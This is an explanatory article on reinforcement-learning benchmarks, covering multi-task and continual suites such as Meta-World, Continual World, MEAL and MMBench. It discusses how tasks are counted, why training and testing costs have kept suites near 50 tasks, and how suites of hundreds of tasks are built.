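# Evaluating reinforcement-learning agents on hundreds of tasks, and why multi-task and continual benchmarks have been small

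## Tasks, suites and the agents trained on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator or a game, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens there. Such agents have learned to control the plasma in a fusion experiment and to steer balloons in the stratosphere. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meta-World+* that each of these agents could do only the job it had trained for. Multi-task and continual reinforcement learning aim to produce a single agent with many skills. Researchers compare such agents on suites, which are fixed sets of tasks that every method runs under the same rules. Most suites have had between 5 and 50 tasks.

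### The decision problem

At each step, an agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action, and the simulator computes the next state and a reward. In one task from *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a simulated robot arm has to close a drawer. The state is a list of 39 numbers: the position of the gripper and how far it is open, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same measurements from the previous step, and the position of the goal. An action is four numbers, three for moving the gripper through space and one for the force of its fingers. The reward ranges from 0 to 10 and reaches 10 when the drawer is shut.

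An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to a cutoff, after which the simulator resets the scene and the agent tries again. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most work discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37 percent of an immediate one.

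The Markov decision process combines all this into one object, which McLean and colleagues write as M = (S, A, P, P₀, R, γ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the probability of each next state given the current state and action, P₀ the probabilities of the starting states, R the reward, and γ the discount. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A task is one such process. On a strict reading, changing any element of the tuple produces another task, and Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) adopt that reading in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*.

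### One policy for many tasks

Multi-task reinforcement learning trains one policy on all K tasks of a suite at the same time. The policy takes an extra input z that identifies the current task, so it becomes π(a|s,z). Usually z is a "one-hot" vector, a list of K numbers with a 1 in the current task's place and zeros elsewhere. Training maximizes the average of the expected returns:

J(π) = (1/K) · Σₖ E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₖ(t) ]

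Here rₖ(t) is the reward at step t of an episode of task k, the inner sum is the discounted return of that episode, and E is the average over possible episodes. Every task has the same weight. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A GPU-Parallel Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, use this form for Hebero, a suite of 40 manipulation tasks, and test the policy on the same 40 tasks.

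The agent receives the label z because observations alone often do not determine what it should do. Two tasks may show the same arm above the same table and differ only in which object has to move. One-hot labels cannot represent a task outside the list, so some newer work replaces them with written instructions.

A task with large rewards can dominate an average of returns, so Yu and colleagues gave all their tasks a similar reward scale and scored agents by success rate instead. An episode typically succeeds if the object ends up within a few centimeters of its goal. Averaging either measure also hides how performance varies across tasks. A policy that always solves 25 of 50 tasks and never solves the others scores 50 percent, the same as a policy that solves every task half the time.

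Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, concede that training a separate agent for each task, and using the task's label to pick the right one, is a very strong baseline. But memory and training effort grow with every task, and nothing learned on one task, such as opening a drawer, helps with another, such as opening a door. Researchers train one shared policy instead in the hope that related tasks have common structure. Yu and colleagues designed their suite to have such structure because earlier multi-task work had relied on Atari video games, which differ so much that agents gained little from learning them together and often did worse.

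In multi-task training, an agent has access to every task throughout and is tested only on those tasks. An agent trained on ten tasks could pass the test without being able to learn an eleventh.

Meta-reinforcement learning tests that ability. The agent trains on one set of tasks to become quick at learning, and researchers then measure it on held-out tasks. It receives no task label and has to work out what the new task is from a few attempts; McLean and colleagues allow ten episodes. Success rates can be much lower on held-out tasks than on training tasks. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, RL², which adapts through a recurrent network's memory, succeeded 86.9 percent of the time on ten training tasks and 35.8 percent on five held-out ones.

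In continual reinforcement learning, an agent trains on tasks one after another. While it trains on the fifth task, it can no longer practice the first four, but the final test covers all five. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) gives each task one million environment steps before moving on to the next. Sequential training raises two questions that simultaneous training does not: how much performance on early tasks declines (forgetting), and whether old tasks speed up or slow down the learning of new ones (forward transfer). Liu and colleagues define the objective as the average return over the tasks seen so far, because the number of tasks still to come is unknown to the agent.

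Their version also keeps the physics of the world fixed and changes only the rewards and starting states. They explain this choice with the example of a box on a line. If pushing the box right from the same position has one effect in task A and a conflicting one in task B, no single model of the world can be correct for both unless it also receives the task's label. The solutions can coexist if both tasks belong to one larger world with the same physics. Many continual suites do not meet this condition, so they require a label too.

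Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that "lifelong" and "continual" are often used interchangeably, though work called lifelong tends to emphasize fast adaptation and work called continual, avoiding forgetting. They describe multi-task learning as a "timeless version" of continual learning.

### What counts as one task

Meta-World has 50 tasks, such as opening a door, pressing a button and putting a peg in a hole, all for the same simulated arm on the same table. Within each task, the positions of objects and goals vary. Yu and colleagues call this variation parametric because a few numbers describe it completely. The difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window is non-parametric, because no setting of such numbers turns one task into the other.

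Several standard task sets come from these 50. MT10 uses ten of them for multi-task training (reach, push, pick and place, open a door, open a drawer, close a drawer, press a button from above, insert a peg, open a window, open a box), and MT50 uses all 50. ML10 and ML45 are for meta-learning, with 10 and 45 training tasks respectively and five held-out tasks each. McLean and colleagues added MT25 and ML25 in 2025 and let users assemble their own sets. MT1 and ML1 each contain a single task with many goal positions.

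Meta-World's MT1, MT10 and MT50 sets come with 50 goal positions per task. Yu and colleagues define a task as a combination of reward function, initial object position and target position. By that definition MT1 has 50 training tasks, MT10 has 500 and MT50 has 2,500, and all three figures appear in the original paper. Nearly everyone nonetheless describes Meta-World as a suite of 50 tasks, which is the more useful figure because an agent that can push a block to 50 places has one skill. Earlier meta-learning work had counted such variations as separate tasks, for example different running speeds or directions for one simulated robot.

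James, Ma and colleagues (2019) also had to decide what counts as a separate task when they hand-designed the 100 manipulation tasks in *RLBench*. They observed that "pick up the apple" and "pick up the banana" could be two tasks or one task of the form "pick up the X." They settled on three levels. A task such as stacking blocks has variations, which usually change the target object or its color, and each variation has unlimited episodes, which change the objects' positions. Picking up the banana is therefore a variation in RLBench, whereas "Pick Cube" and "Pick Banana" are separate tasks in MMBench, the 200-task suite that Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) introduced in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*.

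A suite's task count can therefore grow without any change to its content. MTBench, by Joshi and colleagues, contains 20 locomotion tasks for a four-legged robot, such as climbing boxes, crossing stepping stones and weaving between poles. Each task has ten terrains, 200 in all, and the generator could produce any number more. Joshi and colleagues count 20 tasks, although their strict definition of a task would permit 200.

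The strict definition does more than inflate task counts. In MEAL, by Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025), every task in a sequence is the same cooperative cooking game in a newly generated kitchen. Under Meta-World's convention, most of these kitchens would look like variations of one task. Tomilin and colleagues defend the choice by citing earlier findings that agents in this game overfit to a fixed layout and perform poorly after minor changes to it. A new layout that disrupts the old policy serves as a new task for studying forgetting. It is much less useful for measuring breadth of skill, and a sequence of 100 kitchens does not test twice as broad a range of skills as 50 manipulation tasks.

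Repeated tasks also make the task counts of continual suites ambiguous. Continual World's 20-task sequence, CW20, is its 10-task sequence, CW10, run twice. The 16-task sequences in COOM, a suite built on the shooter-game platform ViZDoom, also repeat 8 tasks. CORA, a collection by Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021), includes 15 pairs of game levels in which the agent trains on an easy level and is tested on a harder one. These pairs contain 15 training tasks but 27 different environments, because some test levels appear in two pairs.

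The number of tasks matters because results at one size may not hold at another. Yu and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a store of past experience, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience. On the ten tasks of MT10, the multi-task version of SAC reached 68.3 percent success and the multi-task version of PPO reached 30.5 percent. On the fifty tasks of MT50, SAC reached 38.5 percent and PPO 35.4 percent, so SAC's lead shrank from almost 38 points to about 3. Part of this change may come from the 40 added tasks being harder in themselves, but these results don't show how much is due to their difficulty and how much to their number.

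### How large the suites have been

The size of a suite also depends on how the agent gets its experience. In online training, the agent acts in the simulator and learns from the results. In offline training, which reached large numbers of tasks first, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings from other agents or people and needs a simulator only for testing.

The best-known example is Gato, a single network that Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained on 604 tasks in *A Generalist Agent*. The tasks included playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. They turned all the data into one flat sequence of tokens, the small units that language models process. According to the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), the training was offline and supervised, so Gato learned to reproduce recorded behavior and did not improve by trial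 and error. The count of 604 is also looser than the others, since captioning and chat are not control tasks with a reward for each action.

In *TD-MPC2* (2023), one model learned 80 simulated control tasks from 545 million recorded transitions, each a single step of experience. The transitions came from 240 agents, three per task, each trained on a single task. Collecting this data still required running the simulators, but no agent had to explore all 80 tasks at once.

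Counted as their makers count them, with repeats noted, the main suites compare as follows.

| Suite | Year | Tasks | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 2019 | 10 and 50 | Online; all tasks at once, or meta-learning |
| RLBench | 2019 | 100 | Reinforcement or imitation learning, with generated demonstrations |
| Continual World | 2021 | 10, and 20 (the same 10 twice) | Online, one task after another |
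| CORA | 2021 | Two sequences of 6, one of 15, four of 3 | Online, one task after another |
| COOM | 2023 | 4, 8, and 16 (the same 8 twice) | Online, one task after another |
| TD-MPC2's dataset | 2023 | 80 | Offline, all tasks at once |
| Continual Bench | 2025 | 6 | Online, one task after another |
| MTBench | 2025 | 50 manipulation, 20 locomotion | Online, all tasks at once |
| MEAL | 2025 | Sequences of up to 100 | Online, one task after another |
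| MMBench | 2025 | 200, plus 20 held out | Online after pretraining on demonstrations, all tasks at once |

In Continual Bench, the suite by Liu and colleagues, all tasks share the same physics. RLBench was an early outlier with 100 tasks. Much of its appeal is that a motion planner can generate unlimited demonstrations of every task, while the only reward is a single point on completion. Before 2025, no suite for online training had more than Meta-World's 50 tasks, and the continual ones among them had at most 15 distinct training tasks. According to Tomilin and colleagues, sequences in continual reinforcement learning papers usually have 3 to 10 tasks.

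Hansen and colleagues argue that a policy trained offline to imitate near-expert recordings is limited by their supply and can be only as good as the behavior in them. Gato was trained this way on 604 tasks, so it does not show whether one agent can learn hundreds of control tasks through its own interaction with them. Hansen and colleagues posed that question with MMBench in November 2025. Their agent collected experience on all 200 MMBench tasks during a single training run, though it started from a small number of demonstrations of each.

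## Why training costs keep suites small

Researchers usually attribute the small size of most suites to computing time. Several groups have documented this reason for continual suites. For multi-task suites, computing time explains only part of their small size, since the number of tasks barely rose when much faster simulators arrived.

### The price of one comparison

Results in reinforcement learning vary a good deal from one random seed to the next, so researchers train each method several times. They also try out different hyperparameters, which are values such as the learning rate that someone has to fix before training starts. The computing time for a comparison is roughly a product:

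hours = (tasks × steps per task × runs × methods × settings) ÷ steps per hour

Tuning usually takes fewer runs per setting than the final comparison, so the product somewhat overstates the compute tuning needs. But every term grows with the number of tasks.

The steps per hour depend on the learning algorithm as well as the simulator. Joshi and colleagues trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks for 200 million steps in the same GPU-based simulator. PPO finished in about 22 minutes and SAC in about 12 hours, or roughly 150,000 and 4,600 steps per second. SAC spends the extra time updating its networks. When they cut SAC's updates to match PPO's, it ran as fast as PPO, but its success rate fell to nearly zero.

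The number of steps per task varies even more. Continual World uses a modest one million steps for each robot task. Wołczyk and colleagues say that a sequence of ten Atari games takes 100 million steps or more, and that an 11-task campaign in the strategy game StarCraft often takes more than a billion.

McLean and colleagues report timings for their multi-task runs on a machine with a 24-core processor and one NVIDIA A100, a data-center graphics card. Runs on 10, 25 and 50 tasks took about 6, 12 and 25 hours, or around half an hour per task. They compared five methods and trained each from ten seeds. If all five methods are equally fast, the 50-task runs come to 5 × 10 × 25 = 1,250 GPU-hours, or 52 days on a single A100. McLean and colleagues also ran the methods under two versions of Meta-World's reward functions, which doubles the total to about 2,500 GPU-hours. This excludes tuning, because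 they took the hyperparameters from each method's original publication. Trying eight settings per method, with one run each, would have added another 1,000 GPU-hours.

At the same half hour per task, a run on 200 tasks would take 100 hours, and the comparison of five methods, with ten runs each, would take 5,000 GPU-hours. A group with only 1,250 GPU-hours could do just two or three runs per method, which would make it hard to tell similar methods apart. Wołczyk and colleagues found that they usually needed about 20 seeds to get informative confidence intervals.

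The 100-hour estimate is probably low. The success rate of McLean and colleagues' basic agent fell as the set grew from 10 to 50 tasks, and they suspect its network was too small. A larger network makes every update slower. The size needed depends on the method. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), a study of simulated humanoid robots, one competing method has a billion parameters and the study's own method has 16 million.

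These costs explain why a university group with a few graphics cards would hesitate over 200 tasks. Hansen and colleagues warn that online training on many tasks "may be prohibitively expensive" for people with limited computing resources. But the cost rises smoothly with the number of tasks, so it gives no particular reason to stop at 50. A well-funded laboratory could have paid for 200 tasks years earlier.

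### Why sequences of tasks cost more

A multi-task agent can practice all its tasks at once, and Hansen and colleagues split their agent's simulators, stored experience and network updates over several processes and graphics cards. In continual learning, task 12 cannot start until the agent has finished task 11, because the aim is to measure how earlier training affects later training. Extra machines can run other seeds and methods, but they can't start the next task early. According to Wołczyk and colleagues, this made evaluation so demanding that it pushed the field toward toy problems.

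Continual World was designed to need little computation, but a single run of its 20-task sequence still takes about 100 hours on an eight-core machine without a graphics card. Continual World compares seven continual-learning methods and plain fine-tuning, with 20 seeds each. Those 160 runs take about 16,000 hours of running time, with three or four runs sharing a machine. For four of the methods, the paper also tests eight strengths of the penalty that protects old skills. Even one run per strength for each of these methods on the 20-task sequence would take about 3,200 hours.

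At that speed, a single run of 100 tasks would take about 500 hours, or three weeks. Only faster training within each task can shorten the run. MEAL trains faster by running thousands of copies of the kitchen on a graphics card, and it finishes 100 tasks in about four hours.

Testing makes things worse. To draw a curve of how each skill holds up, researchers stop at regular intervals and test the agent on every task in the sequence. A longer sequence has more of these stops, and each stop covers more tasks. Suppose there are K tasks with D training steps each, a test after every E steps, and a cost of c steps to test one task once. Then

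training steps = K × D

test steps = (K × D ÷ E) × K × c = K² × D × c ÷ E

Continual World trains for a million steps per task and tests all tasks every 20,000 steps. Each test is ten episodes of 200 steps, so c is 2,000. That schedule gives the following totals for one run.

| Tasks in the sequence | Training steps | Test steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 20 | 20 million | 40 million |
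| 100 | 100 million | 1 billion |

Going from 10 tasks to 100 multiplies the training steps by ten and the test steps by a hundred. Running time grows a little less steeply than the total number of steps, because a test step takes less computation than a training step. SAC updates its networks about once per simulator step during training, but during a test it only has to choose actions. Wołczyk and colleagues do not say how their 100 hours divide between training and testing.

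Tomilin and colleagues treat repeated testing as an inherent part of continual reinforcement learning, and say most sequences have stayed short because of the growth in training and testing time. The quadratic growth in testing is partly a choice, though. Continual World computes forgetting from two measurements per task, one at the end of training on that task and one at the end of the sequence. Its forward-transfer score needs only the tests made on a task while the agent is training on it. With just those tests, 100 tasks would need about 10 million test steps, and the number would grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. Researchers would lose the curve that shows when a skill decayed, and could not compute MEAL's forgetting score, which averages the losses over all the time after a task ends.

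Measuring forward transfer requires additional training. Pan and colleagues explain that the usual definition compares the agent's learning curve on each task with that of an agent trained on the task alone. Together, these single-task runs take about as much training as one sequence, though researchers can run them on different machines and use the same set for every method.

Three groups that designed continual suites, including Tomilin and colleagues, have named computing time as a limit on their own designs or on the field's. Wołczyk and colleagues chose ten of Meta-World's 50 tasks to balance difficulty against computing time, and cut the agent's observations to 12 numbers for the same reason. Powers and colleagues ruled out visually realistic simulators for their longer sequences because such simulators are generally too slow.

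Suites also stayed small for reasons other than training cost. Wołczyk and colleagues tested a 30-task sequence and their findings held, so they had little reason to require other researchers to run one. They added that longer sequences would be necessary to see what happens when a network runs out of capacity.

### Hand-written rewards

MTBench is a useful test of whether limited computing keeps suites small. Joshi and colleagues had a simulator fast enough for a billion steps per run, but they still settled on Meta-World's 50 manipulation tasks plus 20 for a walking robot. They considered pooling several small, popular task sets but rejected the idea because the tasks overlapped too much to add variety. They did not have enough distinct, working tasks for a larger suite.

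Building a task takes labor. Each Meta-World task needs a success test and a dense reward, meaning one that signals progress at every step. McLean and colleagues describe how the suite's designers first wrote a reward for picking up an object and placing it, then adapted it to the other tasks by deleting the steps that didn't apply. On some tasks, an agent that maximized the resulting reward still rarely succeeded. For the second version, the designers wrote 50 mostly separate reward functions. They required that PPO be able to learn each task within 20 million steps, and where it could not, they could add terms to the reward until it did. PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90 percent on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Running that check once over the whole suite takes a billion steps, so designing the rewards takes computing time as well as labor.

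The work of tuning rewards doesn't carry over well to a new robot, either. When Joshi and colleagues replaced Meta-World's Sawyer robot arm with a Franka Panda, they had to readjust each task's reward function to make sure an agent could solve it.

These steps are all documented, but the claim that they kept suites near 50 tasks is an inference, because neither group reports how many hours the work took. RLBench, with 100 hand-designed tasks, is a partial counterexample. It gives the agent a single point of reward for completing a task, so its designers didn't have to write dense rewards, but the agent's problem is harder.

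### Tasks that agents cannot get started on

An agent that receives a reward only on completion must reach the solution by chance before it can learn anything. Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect in their cooking game, using a standard method for reducing forgetting. On a scale where 1 is the pace of a single perfect cook, agents averaged 0.90 when they also received rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and 0.19 when they were rewarded only for delivering soup.

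Training on many tasks at once does not solve the problem. The walking robot in MTBench earns reward only for moving toward the next waypoint, and agents became overly cautious on the harder courses. Plain PPO covered 54.5 percent of those courses on average. It reached 68.1 percent when Joshi and colleagues started it on the easiest terrain and moved it to harder terrain as it improved.

Hansen and colleagues consider learning from scratch increasingly infeasible as tasks grow in number and complexity, so they supply 10 to 40 demonstrations for each MMBench task. To produce these, they had to train a separate agent on every task. Anyone building a 200-task suite the same way would need to complete 200 single-task training runs before releasing it.

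Exploration limits the size of a suite because a task that no method can solve gives every method a zero, which doesn't help compare them. Wołczyk and colleagues left out the Meta-World tasks that were too easy, as well as those that were too hard to learn in a million steps, so difficulty is a documented reason for Continual World's small size. Difficulty may also have kept other suites small, but it is harder to distinguish from training cost there, since some tasks that look impossible might be solved with a longer run.

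### Software that does not fit together

An obvious way to avoid building tasks by hand is to borrow them from several existing suites, as MMBench does. Its tasks run in robot simulators, two-dimensional game engines and an Atari emulator. Hansen and colleagues report that this mixture made it harder to run tasks in parallel and to integrate the software. They distribute the benchmark as a Docker image, which packages working versions of all the required programs.

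A suite can also become outdated. Meta-World depended on two packages that were no longer supported, OpenAI's Gym and a Python connector to the physics simulator MuJoCo, so McLean and colleagues had to rebuild it on the packages' successors. Fast simulators also lacked a feature. According to Joshi and colleagues, none came with a ready way to divide the simulated environments on one graphics card among different tasks.

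These obstacles are real, but they look like the weakest of the causes. The people who describe them overcame them with ordinary engineering, so the obstacles probably delayed large suites more than they prevented them.

### The pull of published numbers

New suites tend to reuse old tasks. Joshi and colleagues chose Meta-World over RLBench and other large sets partly for continuity with earlier multi-task research. Wołczyk and colleagues wanted easy comparison with work in neighboring fields. Tomilin and colleagues argue that a familiar platform makes a suite easier to start using, and note that Continual World became one of the most widely adopted continual suites even though it reuses existing tasks.

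Researchers can also save compute by copying baseline results from earlier papers, but only on a suite that others have already used. By the Meta-World+ timings, training the new method on 50 tasks with ten runs takes 250 GPU-hours, and copying four baselines instead of training them saves 1,000. McLean and colleagues warn against copying baselines.

Researchers still use small and medium-sized task sets a year after MMBench. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* tests on groups of 9 and 14 humanoid tasks. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) uses Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated movement tasks. Its experiments start from TD-MPC2 models already trained on 70 tasks and train them on ten more. They use published copies of those models where available, which saves some of the training on the original tasks.

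A large collection of tasks isn't necessarily a suite, either. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) pools 160 tasks from three existing sources to study the effect of increasing the number of tasks, and states that the collection is not proposed as a new benchmark.

Designers have documented their preference for familiar tasks. The claim that this preference also keeps later users on small suites is inferred from the tasks those users chose, and some of them had other reasons. The humanoid study used its tasks because they were still hard, whereas existing methods had largely mastered the more common ones. Familiarity may also come to favor larger suites. All the experiments in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use MMBench's 200 tasks, and each paper that does this adds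 results for later papers to compare with.

### Why suites for language-model agents are larger

Suites of several hundred tasks are common for language-model agents, which use a language model to choose actions such as running code or searching the web. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, has 500 tasks. Reinforcement-learning suites are smaller mostly because their agents need more steps per task. Researchers normally test an already trained language model on a suite, while a reinforcement-learning agent has to train on the suite itself.

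In Continual World, an agent trains on each task for a million steps, while a test on one task takes 2,000, or 500 times fewer. The 20 million training steps in one run would be enough to run the same test on 10,000 tasks with a trained agent.

In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a language model's internal states to predict when an agent needs to compress its history or look something up in it. They did not change the language model itself. They tested the resulting system on WorkBuddyBench, a separate suite that shares no questions with the 600 used to develop it. They had recorded 2,521 long runs on those 600 questions, or about four attempts per question, whereas a Continual World agent makes 5,000 attempts at each task.

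Even without training on the suite, a large language model needs far more computation to choose one action than a small control network does. The model also had to be trained beforehand, but that training happens once and serves every suite. A developer who trained the model by reinforcement learning on the suite's own tasks would again need the full amount of training computation. Test-only suites also take less work to design, because a check at the end of each task is enough when no agent has to learn from the score.

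Reinforcement-learning suites can't copy this directly, since they compare ways of learning and a method can't be scored until an agent has trained with it. The held-out tasks in meta-learning come closest. Each allows only ten episodes of adaptation, so adding more tasks would take very little computing time. ML45 still has only five because Meta-World has 50 tasks and the other 45 are used for training.

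## Assembling hundreds of distinct tasks

Designers who want hundreds of tasks can collect them from existing suites, write new ones, or have a program generate them. Hansen and colleagues built MMBench mostly by collecting, taking 159 of its 200 tasks from earlier work. They added 22 new tasks and variants in the same domains and wrote 19 arcade-style tasks under the name MiniArcade. MEAL's kitchens are all generated by a program. Collected tasks are more varied, but somebody has to reconcile the different rules they follow. Generating another task takes almost no work, but a generator's tasks are all of one kind.

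### Collecting existing tasks

The 200 tasks fall into ten domains of very unequal size.

| Domain | Tasks | Contents | Main changes for MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 49 | Robot arm at a table | One task dropped |
| ManiSkill3 | 36 | Robot arms, walking robots, simple control problems | Five tasks added, early endings off |
| Atari | 27 | Video games | 1,000-step limit, new observations and actions |
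| DMControl | 21 | Simple simulated bodies | Scores rescaled |
| MiniArcade | 19 | Two-dimensional games | All new |
| DMControl Extended | 16 | More goals and bodies for DMControl | Five tasks added |
| OGBench | 12 | Mazes and ball pushing | Rewards, goal positions and new mazes added |
| Box2D | 8 | Two-legged walker and lunar lander in 2D | Early endings off, images added |
| MuJoCo | 6 | Classic simulated robots | Early endings off |
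| RoboDesk | 6 | Robot arm at a desk | Six of nine tasks used |

Some of these changes alter the problem itself. In the usual MuJoCo version of Hopper, a one-legged robot, the episode stops when the robot falls. Hansen and colleagues removed these early endings so that every task runs for a fixed number of steps, as DMControl tasks always have. A fallen Hopper now lies on the ground or tries to get up until the episode ends. Falling therefore affects the score differently, so scores on this version are not comparable with those in earlier papers.

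Atari needed the most work. A human-level agent can keep a single game of Assault going for more than 100,000 steps. Hansen and colleagues stop every game at 1,000 steps, so the agent plays only the opening of a long game, and they adjusted the score scale for the shorter games. They also chose a version of the emulator that translates continuous actions, which the other domains use, into joystick positions. The emulator doesn't supply a compact description of the scene, as a robot simulator does, so the agent reads the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead. Hansen and colleagues call this "admittedly not ideal", since it limits what an agent can carry from one game to another.

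OGBench was designed for offline learning, and some of its tasks had no dense reward. Hansen and colleagues wrote the missing rewards and added the goal's position to the agent's observations. They also dropped one Meta-World task, Shelf Place, because of a fault in the simulation.

A benchmark built from existing tasks must also follow their licenses. DMControl uses the Apache 2.0 license and OGBench uses the MIT license, both of which put few conditions on reuse. The Atari emulator is under version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms.

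Once the tasks were running, the step that used the most computing was training the single-task agents that recorded the demonstrations. Each agent trained for 5 million steps, or 10 million for an Atari game. A 5-million-step run took about six hours on an NVIDIA RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, and Hansen and colleagues put the total at 1,300 GPU-hours. One run of Newt, the single agent they trained on all 200 tasks, takes 4.6 days on two such cards, or about 220 GPU-hours, so preparing the demonstrations took about as much GPU time as six runs of Newt.

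These single-task runs also suggest that the tasks are learnable. The separate agents finished with an average normalized score of 0.80. Atari was the weakest domain at 0.51, though a score of 1 may be unattainable in some tasks.

### Writing new tasks

The easiest way to add a task is to give an existing robot a new goal, because the simulator is already built and the designer only has to write and test a reward. Eleven of the 16 tasks in DMControl Extended date from *TD-MPC2*, and most of them reuse a robot this way, with goals such as running backward or jumping. Hansen and colleagues added 22 more tasks. Five are in DMControl Extended and use three new robots, Jumper, Spinner and Giraffe, and five are in ManiSkill3. The other 12 appear to be mostly new OGBench mazes and Box2D variants.

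MiniArcade took more work because Hansen and colleagues also had to write the games. It has 22 tasks in 14 games, and 19 of the tasks are in the training set. In one game, the agent steers a rocket through asteroids to collect coins. In another, it alternates between chasing and fleeing. Hansen and colleagues avoided most of the repairs that the collected tasks needed, because they could give every MiniArcade task a fixed length, a well-defined reward, and both compact and image observations from the start.

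Hansen and colleagues expect larger sets of environments to keep improving agents, and they name procedural generation and AI agents as promising ways to build such sets. They present this as future work, and MMBench provides no evidence on how well AI-written tasks would work. Even when an environment works, its rewards can need rewriting, as Meta-World's did. A person or program would also have to show that each AI-written task is solvable and differs from those already in the suite.

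### Generating tasks with a program

MEAL uses the cooperative game Overcooked, in which agents carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Tomilin and colleagues wrote a generator that builds each kitchen on a grid of square tiles:

1. It draws a width and a height at random from a set range.
2. It puts a wall around the edge.
3. It places the stations at random: onion pile, plate pile, pot and serving counter.
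4. It adds inner walls until they reach a target density.
5. It places the agents and removes tiles that they cannot reach.
6. It runs a solvability check, and accepts the kitchen only if the agents can cook and deliver at least one soup.

A random seed controls the whole process, so researchers who use the same seed get the same kitchens. Anyone reporting results on generated tasks should give the seed and the generator version, since a later change to the code could produce different kitchens from the same seed.

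The grid's size and the density of the walls define three levels of difficulty.

| Level | Width and height | Wall density | Typical kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 7 tiles | About 15% | Stations close together; one agent can often do everything |
| 2 | 8 to 9 tiles | About 25% | Longer routes and narrow passages where agents block each other |
| 3 | 10 to 11 tiles | About 35% | Often split into separate regions |

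Inside the outer wall, a Level 1 kitchen has 16 to 25 tiles and a Level 3 kitchen has 64 to 81. In a Level 3 kitchen that is split in two, the agents can make soup only by handing ingredients and dishes to each other across the counters. The solvability check presumably tests the two agents as a pair, because many of these kitchens would fail if either agent were tested alone.

This check takes far less compute than training an agent for six hours on each task, but it shows only that some sequence of moves delivers a soup, not that a learning agent will find it.

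A generator also lets designers make a suite harder as agents improve. If agents master Level 3, Tomilin and colleagues can generate harder kitchens by enlarging the grid, although wall density has a practical limit. A designer who relies on collected tasks has to find or write harder ones.

However, changing the size or walls of a kitchen does not change the recipe. Tomilin and colleagues chose to study one game in depth rather than many superficially, and they added three other cooperative environments to show that MEAL is not tied to Overcooked. In one, agents navigate around obstacles, and in another, they fight a battle between small units.

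### How many tasks are really different

MMBench has 200 tasks by the strict definition, but the task lists that Hansen and colleagues publish suggest that fewer are distinct. For example, 14 of them, or 7 percent, are versions of the cart-pole, in which a cart slides along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. That is more tasks than MMBench includes from OGBench or Box2D. DMControl, ManiSkill3 and MiniArcade each include the same four versions, in which the agent either balances the pole or swings it up from below, with either a dense or a sparse reward. MiniArcade adds a fifth, called Cartpole Tremor, and MuJoCo's Inverted Pendulum is also a pole on a cart.

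ManiSkill3 has 17 tasks that involve picking something up. Thirteen differ mainly in the object, such as a fork, a mug or a baseball. The other four use a cube and differ in the robot arm or the way the agent controls it. Under RLBench's rule for variations, the first 13 would count as one task.

Under a stricter count, the cart-poles would become three tasks (balance, swing-up and tremor) and the 17 picking tasks would become one. ManiSkill3's Hopper Stand and Hopper Hop would be merged with the DMControl tasks of the same names. That would leave 200 − 11 − 16 − 2 = 171 tasks. The two versions of Pong and some of the mazes for a moving point could also be merged.

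In MMBench, Hansen and colleagues sometimes choose the convention that gives fewer tasks. OGBench's designers treated different goal positions in one maze as different tasks, while MMBench counts them as one. But MMBench counts Box2D's two-legged walker on five kinds of terrain as five tasks. Joshi and colleagues would probably have counted one, since they put ten terrains into each locomotion task in MTBench.

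*Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* draws its 160 tasks from Meta-World, DMControl and a family of MuJoCo locomotion tasks. Meta-World can supply at most 50, so at least 110 come from the other two sources. Many of those 110 are probably parametric variations rather than separate skills, since MMBench has only 43 tasks from its DMControl, DMControl Extended and MuJoCo domains combined.

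### Measuring overlap by transfer

Task names are a rough guide to how distinct tasks are, because two tasks with the same name may look quite different to a neural network. Transfer is a more direct measure. If task B is a copy of task A, an agent trained on A performs as well on B from the start as it did on A at the end of training. If the two tasks have nothing in common, it learns B no faster than an agent starting from scratch, and perhaps more slowly.

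Doing this for a whole suite takes a lot of compute. Transfer from A to B can differ from transfer from B to A, so 200 tasks give 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs. Hansen and colleagues published all their single-task agents, which would save the training on A. If each test on B takes 100,000 steps, as in their own transfer experiments, then at the speed of their single-task runs each pair would take about seven minutes and the suite about 4,800 GPU-hours. Testing only the 14 cart-pole tasks would take 182 pairs and about 22 GPU-hours. It therefore makes sense to start with the groups whose names suggest overlap, after giving their observations and actions a common format.

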